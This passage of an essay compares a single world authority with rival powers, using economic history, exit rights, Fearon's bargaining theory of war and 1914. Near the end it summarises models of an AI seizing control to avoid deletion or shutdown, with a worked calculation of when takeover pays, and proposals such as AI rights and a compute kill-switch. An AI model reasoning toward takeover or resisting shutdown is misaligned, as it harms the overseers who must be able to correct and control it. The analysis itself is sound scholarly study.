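AI can also make planners less dependent on managers' honesty in some cases. A planner with sensors in a steelworks need not ask the manager how much it can produce. Data are less useful for predicting the results of things nobody has tried. Sales data show what customers bought last year, but not whether they would like a dish that no café has served. A cook with an idea for one has to be free to try it. People may also stop learning things worth recording. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a model in which people who work out their own problems also add to the knowledge that everyone shares. When AI gives them good personal advice, they make less effort and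 add less to that knowledge.

Central control may be dangerous even where it becomes more efficient. Monitoring every workplace closely enough to catch dishonest managers would also make it easy to find political opponents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralisation can also concentrate political power.

### A single authority can allow markets

None of these comparisons is between a singleton and a world without one. West Germany and South Korea had governments that enforced contracts, issued money and could overrule any company. Their advantage over their neighbours was that they let firms and households make most economic decisions under that common authority. China's government likewise allowed household farming without giving up any of its political power. A world government could also leave most economic decisions to firms and households and still be a singleton in Bostrom's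 sense.

The record is therefore strong evidence against a singleton that plans the whole economy, but much weaker evidence against one that keeps the peace, limits copying and leaves production to markets. Goldstein and Salib use Hayek's argument in their case against a singleton, but they need a further reason to reject one that leaves production to markets.

Still, a world authority would lack some of the help that the planned economies had. The Soviet bloc based the prices for trade among its members on world market prices, which a world authority that planned everything could not do. Planners could also compare their countries with richer ones and see that something had gone wrong. A world authority that allowed markets would have plenty of prices to use, but its subjects would depend on it to keep allowing those markets. Chinese farmers who had gone back to family plots in the early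 1960s lost them again when Mao changed his mind, and waited more than fifteen years for another chance.

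## Divided Europe, imperial China and the right to leave

The Chinese farmers who lost their family plots in 1962 had nowhere else to go. Nobody would have anywhere else to go under a single world authority, so premise 5 concerns liberty as well as wealth. An exit right is the effective freedom to leave one authority and live under another. Europeans had more of this freedom than the subjects of the Chinese empire because Europe had many rulers. Several economic historians think this helped Europe grow rich first.

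### Patrons, refugees and printers

Christopher Columbus took his plan to sail west to Asia to the king of Portugal in about 1484, and the king's experts rejected it. He and his brother then tried the courts of Spain, England and France. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain agreed to pay in 1492, although their own advisers had opposed it. The experts were right, because Columbus thought Japan lay about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, when the distance is more than 10,000. His crews would have starved on the way to Asia, but they reached a continent that neither he nor the experts knew about, and Spain profited from it. Having several possible patrons can rescue a good idea that one ruler misjudges, but it can also let a bad one go ahead.

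Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, as far as East Africa, with fleets much larger than Columbus's. The court then stopped funding the voyages. Officials disliked the cost and the court had a northern frontier to defend, so the decision may have been sensible. But Zheng He's captains had no second Chinese court to offer their ships to, and the government also banned private overseas trade for most of the period until 1567.

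In 1685 Louis XIV of France withdrew the rights of the Huguenots, the country's Protestants, and forbade them to emigrate. Perhaps 150,000 or more left anyway. The ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia invited them in. The economist Erik Hornung (2014) found that about a century later, textile workshops were more productive in the Prussian towns where more Huguenots had settled.

Books could cross borders too. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his work, a Dutch publisher brought out his *Two New Sciences* in Leiden. In the 1770s and 1780s, by contrast, the Qianlong emperor's officials searched all of China for disloyal books and suppressed more than 2,000 titles.

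The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that political division gave Europe a competitive market for ideas. Scholars across the continent read each other's work and exchanged letters, so a scholar who fled his ruler could keep his audience. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited because no later empire replaced the Roman one. Nobody could shut down an innovation everywhere, and military rivalry pushed states to improve their institutions.

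### Why China united and Europe did not

Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300. China spent 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800 under one authority. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, trace the difference to the direction of outside threats. China's main enemies were nomads from the steppe to the north, while Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east. In their model, an army based in the capital loses strength as it moves away:

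strength at distance *t* = *M* − β*t*²

where *M* is its strength at the capital and β measures how quickly distance weakens it. The cost of the army rises with the square of *M*.

Suppose a continent is 2,000 kilometres across, *t* is in hundreds of kilometres, β is 1, and an enemy of strength 20 threatens each end. An empire with a central capital needs an army of 120, because the army loses 100 on the way to either frontier. Two separate states with capitals 200 kilometres from the frontiers need armies of only 24 each, which together cost about a twelfth as much. If only one end is threatened, the empire can move its capital there, also manage with 24, and pay for the army by taxing the whole continent. A frontier state could tax only half the continent and would also have to arm against its neighbour.

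The Chinese record fits this fairly well. When China was unified, its capital was at Chang'an or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, more than 80 percent of the time. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with an increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united. Ko and colleagues note that China's examination system for officials also helped hold the empire together.

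Another explanation is that mountains and seas divided Europe. Critics point out that mountains cover over 37% of modern China but little more than 10% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, reply that the location of the mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and Pyrenees separate several fertile regions of similar size, whereas China has one dominant plain in the north.

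To test this, they simulated 2,500 years of history on a world map divided into hexagons, each a separate state in 1000 BCE. Neighbours fight more often over productive land, and rugged or very hot or cold land is harder to conquer. Border areas sometimes secede. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the results, so one state scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. By 1500, China's average score over thirty runs was close to 1 and Europe's was about 0.2.

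When the researchers removed all obstacles to conquest from the simulation, Europe still united later than China, but it caught up within a few centuries. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the researchers also made all land equally productive. The simulation has limits, since it produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. But if the result is roughly right, Europeans could choose between rulers largely because of terrain, and they might have lost that choice if conquest had been easier. A future with many powers would need some barrier to conquest, as Europe had in the Alps.

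### What division cost

European rulers fought each other almost constantly and taxed their subjects heavily to pay for it. According to Ko and colleagues, the average European paid 58 grams of silver in tax in 1750 and the average Chinese about 12. Those taxes equalled 27% of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6% in China. If the freedom to leave had been the main influence on taxes, Europe's should have been lower than China's. The Dutch Republic, which took in and tolerated many Huguenot refugees and printed Galileo, collected 189 grams per person, more than any other country in the comparison.

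China had fewer wars than Europe, but they were deadlier. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, and only two in Europe, though such figures are rough. China's population fell by about a third, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome was the Black Death. Ko and colleagues suggest that China lost technical knowledge in its population collapses, because before modern records much of it existed only in people's heads. This is a conjecture, but it offers a reason to distrust unity even when the central government is competent. A world authority would face no outside invaders, but it could still collapse from within, and the collapse would affect the whole world.

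Europe's rivalries also did enormous harm elsewhere. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that constant war made Europeans unusually good at fighting with gunpowder, and that they had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914. European and American slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic. Anyone who credits European division with a Huguenot's freedom to leave France has to count the harm to these people as well. Unity would not necessarily have spared them, since united empires such as Rome also conquered, and Qing China destroyed the Zunghar khanate, the last great nomadic state, in the 1750s.

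The link between division and growth is also weak. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, and Southeast Asia had many rival states but did not industrialise. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that Southeast Asia's states were tiny and fragile, while Europe's were medium-sized. That is plausible, but it changes the theory from "division brings growth" to a much narrower claim, for which there is really only one example.

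### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) distinguishes two ways people respond when an organisation lets them down. They can use "exit", which means taking their business elsewhere, or "voice", which means staying and complaining in the hope of improving things. He cites the Nambikuara of central Brazil, among whom families moved to another band if a chief demanded too much or failed to find food. This kept chiefs from becoming tyrants but also prevented a state from forming, and Hirschman concedes that such societies were no match for centralised ones that people could not leave. This supports premise 1, because competition between societies eliminated some of the freest ones.

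Money can leave more easily than people. Hirschman quotes Montesquieu, who observed in the eighteenth century that coins, bills of exchange, company shares and ships could move between countries, unlike land. Rulers who wanted commerce therefore had to treat the owners of movable wealth with some care, a protection that people without such wealth lacked. Hirschman also thought that unequal ability to leave had partly ruined American cities, as people with enough money left and racial discrimination kept others in.

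Exit improves an organisation only if losing people hurts it. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the government covered its losses and the customers most likely to complain had switched to road.

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout worked out how the freedom to leave could match people with the government they want. Suppose a park costs each household $200 a year in tax. A hundred households value it at $300 and another hundred at $50. If one government gives everyone a park, the first group gains $10,000 in total and the second loses $15,000. If it builds none, nobody gains or loses. If there are two towns and only one has a park, the households that value it more can live there and the rest can live in the other town, for a total gain of $10,000.

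Tiebout assumed that people know what every town offers, can move without cost and do not depend on a local job. He also assumed that towns do not affect one another, so his model does not cover a town that lets its sewage flow downstream. More importantly for premise 5, his towns are all in one country. A world government could allow as much local variety as he describes, but could also withdraw it.

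### East Germany before and after the Wall

About 2.7 million people moved from East to West Germany between 1949 and August 1961, according to GHDI, an online archive of documents on German history. Around half of them were under 25, as the city of Berlin notes in *Construction of the Berlin Wall*. Half a million people crossed between the two halves of Berlin every day, so East Germans could compare living conditions for themselves.

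In early June 1953, under Soviet pressure and worried by the number of people leaving, the East German government eased its campaign against private farms and businesses and promised refugees their property back if they returned. But it kept a recent increase in work quotas, and on 17 June workers rose up against it. Soviet tanks put down the uprising. About 330,000 people left that year, the most in any year before the Berlin Wall was built.

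The threat of exit therefore won some concessions, but it also gave the government a reason to stop people from leaving. About 200,000 more left in 1960, and in August 1961 the government closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall. Departures soon fell below 20,000 a year. Most of the people allowed to leave were of retirement age, so their departure did not shrink the workforce.

People who want to leave also need a country that will let them in. Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Flight & Division* explains that East Germans could enter West Germany fairly easily because it regarded them as its own citizens. Few people who want to leave a bad government today can enter another country as easily. Only about 4% of the world's population lives outside its country of birth, partly because most countries restrict who may enter.

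In September 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Crowds in Leipzig began to demonstrate, some shouting "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, admits that this did not fit his earlier view of exit and voice as mostly alternatives, since the two together brought the government down. East Germany had done all it could to close its own border, but it could not stop another government from opening one.

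### Small police forces

Polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities are each independent in some matters, lies between a single sovereign and wholly separate states. Elinor Ostrom first tested it on American police. Reformers in the 1960s wanted to merge small forces into large ones. In 1970 she and her students compared three Indianapolis suburbs that had their own police with similar nearby neighbourhoods patrolled by the much larger city force. People in the suburbs reported less crime, faster police responses and better treatment.

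She and Gordon Whitaker then compared two poor, mostly Black suburbs of Chicago with similar districts inside the city. Residents rated the police about equally, although the researchers estimated that the city spent around fourteen times as much. Later studies of many more cities found that small forces patrolled well, but that crime laboratories and radio systems worked better when several forces shared them.

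Few people move because of the police, so exit probably explains little of this. Officers in a small force are more likely to know the residents, and complaints reach the police chief quickly, so residents have more voice. The studies are good evidence against merging authorities just to make them bigger. But all these forces worked under the same state and federal laws, and a resident mistreated by the police could go to a higher court.

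### A world that nobody can leave

Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace but rejected a single world state as the way to reach it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as the territory under them grows. A power that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states, though he thought that states strictly following reason would form a world republic, which existing states would never accept.

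His worry about distance resembles Ko and colleagues' account of an army that weakens with every mile from the capital. The worry is less convincing now that an order can reach any place on Earth in a fraction of a second, so Hanson worries about a world government that works. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem too incompetent on large scales to run a world for long. But he has invented a form, "futarchy", that might be competent enough. Under futarchy, people vote on which goals to pursue, and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them.

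A world futarchy might aim to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. Hanson fears it would be very good at preventing rivals, and that humanity would then dwindle comfortably towards extinction. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he adds that past governments may have left so much to competition mainly because they were bad at running things. If competent government spread among many independent places, some would choose harmful goals and others would do well, whereas a single world government would have to choose well the first time. He thinks variety among governments would be valuable in the long run, despite a painful transition.

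In Hanson's scenario, though, the residents are content and few would want to leave. A right of exit protects people from a government they dislike but does little when a government pleases them while leading them to a bad outcome. Hanson's argument about correcting mistakes is a separate objection to a singleton.

The argument from liberty applies where people are not content. Under a world sovereign, dissidents could not flee across a border or publish abroad. People would have no other country to compare with their own, and no outside government could offer them a way out, as Hungary did in 1989. Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian states were unstable partly because freer and richer countries existed beside them, so a totalitarian world government could last far longer. A singleton need not become totalitarian, but because its subjects could not escape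 if it did, even a fairly small chance of tyranny is a serious objection to it.

### Who guarantees the exit?

A right to leave needs someone to enforce it, which is a difficulty for this argument. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society would be best for everyone, including people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. His "framework for utopia" lets people found whatever communities they like, even communist or strictly religious ones, as long as members can leave. But a community might invade its neighbours or stop its members from leaving, and its children might never learn that other ways of life exist. Nozick accepted that some authority would have to deal with these problems, and he identified the framework with a minimal state.

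Scott Alexander describes a similar world in "Archipelago" (2014), in which people who share an ideal settle an island and live by their own rules. A government over all the islands prevents wars, deals with pollution that drifts between islands, and makes sure that anyone can leave their island. No one can leave the authority of that government, so a defender of the singleton could reasonably claim both schemes as examples of one.

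In American history, a higher authority has both protected and restricted people's freedom to leave. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made it a crime to bring a poor person into the state, protecting the movement that Tiebout's model relies on. But in 1850 Congress had required officials in the free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many then went on to Canada, where American law did not apply. If the same law had covered the whole world, leaving the country would not have protected them.

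An authority can also protect people's right to leave a country while letting its member countries leave the authority itself. The European Union's courts protect the right of citizens to live in any member country, and in 2020 the United Kingdom left the Union without a war. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, so a body that lets its members leave is not one. This seems the best reply to the objection. People who favour many powers can support a common court that protects the right to leave, provided that its members can leave it too.

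Giving communities a right to leave doesn't completely solve the problem, because that right can conflict with the rights of the people inside them. Eleven southern states tried to leave the American union in 1860 and 1861, chiefly to preserve slavery. Letting them go would have respected the states' right to leave while denying the same right to the roughly 3.5 million people enslaved in them. Whoever designs a federation has to decide which of these rights comes first, and protecting individuals may require the power to keep a member in by force.

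### Leaving a host that keeps a copy

A digital mind could travel easily. If an emulation took up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could send it across an ocean in about 22 hours. Paying for hardware at the destination would be harder. The lawyer in Hanson's economy who earns $1.10 an hour and pays $1 for hardware saves ten cents an hour. She would need 7,200 hours to save the $720 that her first month of hardware elsewhere would cost while she looked for work.

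She also needs her host's cooperation in a way that a human emigrant does not. A refugee takes her body with her, but whoever controls the lawyer's hardware can pause her before she sends herself abroad, or alter her so that she no longer wants to go. He can also let her go but keep a copy that has the same memories and the same wish to leave.

If the host keeps a copy of her, he loses almost nothing when she leaves. East Germany lost an engineer whenever one fled, so its government first made concessions and then built a wall. The host can start another copy for the price of the hardware, so he has no more reason to improve than the Nigerian railway had. He can also deal with complaints by deleting a worker who protests and restoring her from a copy made the day before she became unhappy. Competition among many hosts would give her effective exit or voice only if something stopped them from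 keeping copies.

People could hide copies on any sufficiently powerful computer, so enforcing such a rule would require inspectors with very wide access. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky similarly said that reliably prohibiting slavery means controlling what people do with their own computers. Independent states could inspect one another's data centres by treaty, but one state that refused could shelter every abusive host. A world authority could eliminate such shelters, but it would also have the power to pause, alter or copy any digital mind anywhere, and no mind could move beyond its reach.

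Premise 5 is therefore weakest for human beings, because they can take refuge with a rival power and a bad ruler still loses something when they leave. Having many powers would preserve places of refuge for digital minds but could not by itself enable them to get there, so the case for some common enforcement is stronger for them. Whether that enforcement has to come from a singleton depends on whether rival powers can make and keep agreements with each other.

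## The war of 1914: bargaining, trade and peace among rivals

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and within another week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too. About nine million soldiers died. According to premise 4, rivals with no power above them cannot avoid conflicts like this, and they waste resources on arms even when they do not fight. But Europe's great powers had no higher authority between 1871 and 1914 either, and they did not fight one another in those years, so something else must explain why they fought in 1914.

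### Why rivals should be able to settle

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. He sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks both matter in practice.

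Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs A 10 and B 15. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will accept any peaceful share above 50. B can expect 40 − 15 = 25, so it will concede up to 75. Every division that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both than war. This set of settlements is the bargaining range, and its width, 25, is the sum of the two sides' costs. If A were stronger, it would get better terms, but the range would be just as wide.

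The model leaves out the cost of arming in peacetime, which is part of premise 4. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that governments spent about 2.5% of world output on their militaries in 2024. That is a lot of waste, but most of the slack remains.

### Bluffs and secrets

Rivals may fail to settle within the bargaining range because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A demands at least 50 and B at least 55, which together exceed what there is to share. They could settle the disagreement by showing each other their forces and plans, but doing so would help the other side prepare. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan had far better intelligence,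 but Fearon points out that it could not share what it knew without giving away its strategy, and that the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims about its own army.

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds but A does not know how much B minds fighting. Suppose there is a one in four chance that B would count the harm of war as only 5 instead of 15. This tougher B concedes no more than 65. A is sure to get 65 if it asks for that much. If it asks for 75, it gets 75 three times out of four and otherwise a war worth 50, an average of 68.75. A therefore does better to ask for 75 and accept a 25% risk of war. A weaker B would also claim to be tough, so B can prove its toughness only by doing something a weaker B would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and that may bring war closer.

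In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning, since Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this concealment may be why Britain did not give Germany a stronger warning until 29 July, the day after Austria declared war.

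Governments always have secrets, though, and most crises end peacefully. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A defender of the singleton can fairly reply that if some risk of war always remains, it adds up, and a 1% risk each year becomes 63% over a century.

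### Prizes that nobody can divide

France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. If A must have the whole prize or none of it, no outcome lies between 50 and 75. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war than the others, because states can pay each other or make concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. A lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war.

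Rivals could draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions the view that indivisible prizes lead to war only when rivals cannot bind themselves to a lottery. On this view, indivisibility is another case of the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

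### A promise that A cannot keep

Suppose the territory yields 100 in each of five periods, and a war in any period settles who gets everything from then on. The costs are the same as before. B's chance of winning is 0.5 now, so fighting at once gives it

0.5 × 500 − 15 = 235

From the second period, A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9. The remaining four periods will be worth 400, so war would then give A 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350. A will fight rather than accept less, which leaves at most 50 for B. Even if A hands over the whole 100 from the first period, peace gives B no more than 150, so B attacks now. A would promise B a larger share later to avoid this, but nothing could make A keep the promise once it was strong.

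If A's chance rises only to 0.6, a later war would give A 230, which leaves up to 170 for B. Peace can then give B as much as 270, so B has no need to attack. With these costs, peace is possible as long as A's chance in the second period is no higher than about 0.69.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rises by 0.1 in each period until it reaches 0.9, peace is possible throughout, because at each step A can fully compensate B for what B loses.

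Fearon stresses that a declining power fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. This can happen even if B does not fear an attack.

### German fear of Russia

Germany was in B's position in 1914. Russia was enlarging its army and, partly with French loans, building railways that would let it mobilise faster. It expected to finish both by about 1917. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so it would soon stop working. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, the chief of the general staff told him that spring that Germany should fight while it could still win.

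Even without planning an attack, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders feared that this would break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, because Austria would still have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy later.

He does not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk war in case it did not. Some historians think Germany wanted a war all along. Either way, a European authority that could have held Russia to its promises would have removed one reason to risk war, so the case gives premise 4 some support.

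### Trade before the war

The powers that went to war traded heavily with one another. Britain bought more German exports in 1913 than any other country did, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell had argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern wealth depended on credit and contracts. A German army that looted the Bank of England would also ruin German merchants and banks. Angell said that war would be futile, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments might fight anyway. People often misremember him as having said that war had become impossible.

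In Fearon's model, losing trade is one of the costs of war, so more trade widens the bargaining range and can even offset a sudden shift in power. In the five-period example, where A's chance of winning jumps to 0.9, peace becomes possible once the two sides' combined costs reach 110 instead of 25. Trade can therefore prevent war, but only if it is worth a great deal compared with what the rivals are disputing.

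The effect of trade on peace also depends on who trades with whom. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. A country with many trading partners loses less when it fights one of them. Serbia had become such a country by 1914. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until a customs dispute began in 1906. Serbia then found other buyers and could defy its neighbour at less risk to its trade.

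Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) argue that 1914 is a poor counterexample to the theory that trade promotes peace, because the crisis began among the less interdependent powers of eastern Europe, while the more interdependent powers had settled their earlier disputes peacefully. Their argument fits Austria and Serbia well, but it is harder to reconcile with Germany's trade with Russia.

Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care most about the trade they expect in the future. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them has a reason to fight while it still can. Japan relied on the United States for most of its oil until the American government cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked that December. Copeland thinks German leaders in 1914 similarly feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials.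 The evidence for this is weaker than for Japan, since German trade was still growing quickly.

Open capital markets may do more for peace than trade in goods. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke compared pairs of countries between 1950 and 1992 and found that economic development, open capital markets and similar interests were each associated with fewer conflicts. Once he took these into account, democracy no longer made a clear difference. Part of his explanation is that investors take their money out when the leader of an open economy threatens war. A leader who was bluffing would be less willing to bear that loss, so rivals have reason to believe the threat and can settle without fighting. Allan Dafoe (2011) reanalysed the data and argued that Gartzke's result about democracy depended on doubtful statistical choices. Nuclear weapons and American alliances also discouraged war in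 these years, which makes the effect of markets hard to isolate.

### Giving an AI something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the same reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. A capable AI therefore has a reason to disempower people before they can stop it, and people who foresee this have a reason to act first. In the paper's model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

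A right not to be deleted would do little to change this. It benefits the AI only at people's expense, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will respect it once doing so becomes a burden. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People might then trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example. Courts could not enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, but they can enforce billions of small exchanges. Whoever attacks gives up the gains from all future exchanges.

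With these payoffs, trade has to add more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000 before peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack. That much trade would make peace possible, but suspicion could still lead to war, because a side that is attacked gets 1,000 if it also attacks and nothing if it doesn't.

Denis Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step until people shut it down, which they do with probability *p* per step. A reward one step later is worth only γ times as much to it, where γ is less than 1. Seizing control costs *C* and removes the risk of shutdown for good. The AI gains by doing so if

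*C* < γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, control is worth 99 to the AI and staying peaceful is worth 50.25. The AI would then fight if it expected losses from fighting below 48.75. Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace unless fighting would leave the AI worse off, because people who expect a takeover will shut it down first.

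The model's result depends heavily on its assumptions that a takeover always succeeds and that the two sides cannot bargain. If a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, it would need a chance of success above about 51% to gain by fighting, even with no losses from the fighting itself. If legal protection cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, peace would be worth about 91, and the AI would fight only if its losses from fighting were below 8. If trade with people doubled the AI's reward for as long as peace lasted, peace would be worth 100.5, more than control, even at the original 1% risk.

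This depends on people still having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better at every task may gain by leaving some tasks to people and spending its time on more valuable work. They accept that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower people might need nothing from them. Copeland's argument suggests that the danger could begin earlier, when an AI expects human work to become worthless and its trade with people to end. People who watched the AI grow stronger would be in Germany's position in 1914.

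*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs. Like the ems in Hanson's account, it would then have a reason to uphold laws it relied on, including for protection from other AI systems. It could still have this reason after human labour stopped being useful. But AI systems could also protect one another under laws that excluded people.

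### When growth outruns diplomacy

States may face the same problem with each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task. A country that expects such an AI to let its rival dominate the world has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. The danger is greatest if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use the AI that way.

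Faster growth would leave less time to find a settlement. If two equal countries grow at 3% and 2% a year, like the two societies in the earlier example, the faster one takes about 142 years to become four times as large as the other. If its economy instead doubles every month, as Hanson assumed for his em economy, and its rival's doubles every two months, this takes four months. If each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, the faster one's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in that time. By comparison, the United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, the nuclear arms treaty they signed in 2010.

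AI negotiators might reach agreements much faster than diplomats do. If they could adjust the terms every day, a shift in power that looks sudden to people would consist of many small steps, and a gradual shift need not lead to war. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that handing decisions to AI agents is far from certain to bring cooperation and could make conflicts faster and larger.

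### Technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, so that they arrive first. His examples include vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, and software that programmers can prove secure. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free and decentralised. He hopes that better defences can make the world safer without giving a central authority control over AI.

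Fearon's model shows how defence could help a settlement last. Suppose one side's chance of winning depends on who strikes first, while the prize and the costs of war stay the same. A settlement then lasts only if neither side can do better with a surprise attack.

| | A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 to 75 |
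| Attackers favoured | 0.75 | 0.45 | None |
| Defenders favoured | 0.45 | 0.75 | 35 to 90 |

If attackers have the advantage, A wants at least 65 and B will concede no more than 60. Both would still prefer a settlement to war, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Robert Powell (2006) argues that this temptation to strike first and the fear of a rising rival are forms of the same problem.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks this belief narrowed the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war, so it took fewer threats and mobilisations to commit them to fighting.

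Strong defences would also make a rival's growth less alarming. In the five-period example, B can tolerate a much richer A as long as A's chance of conquering B stays below about 0.69. Assadi described the same protection for small societies in space.

Buterin's policy is attractive because a country can pursue much of it without waiting for its rivals. But some defences help attackers too. A country with a perfect missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields in 1972. Vaccines and secure software are less dangerous in this way, although a country might become bolder if it had them and its rivals did not. Sharing them widely would reduce that risk.

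### Promises that rivals can check

A rising power can also gain by limiting its own growth. In the five-period example, war in the first period gives A 240. If A could commit to keeping its chance of winning at or below 0.6, it could avoid war and get up to 265. Fearon notes that European states that won territory once did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains. In AI, a leading country might cap its computing power or give others a share of it.

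Each side has to be able to check that the other is keeping to the limit. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty lasted until 2019 with no higher authority to enforce it. The United States then withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected country.

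In a January 2025 sequel to his essay, Buterin suggested a stronger mechanism to allow a temporary pause in an emergency. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stopped the machine unless three international bodies renewed their approval every week. The approvals would apply to every machine at once, so nobody could exempt a particular one. In the terms of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, this is a "multilateral" commitment device, because it takes effect only if several parties consent.

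Such a system could make a limit on computing power believable, but it would not reveal a better algorithm that got more from the same machines. Governments would also have to install it before any of them had a decisive lead, and keep anyone from building chips without it. Three bodies that can only stop computers have much less power than a world government, but people would still need protection against misuse of that power.

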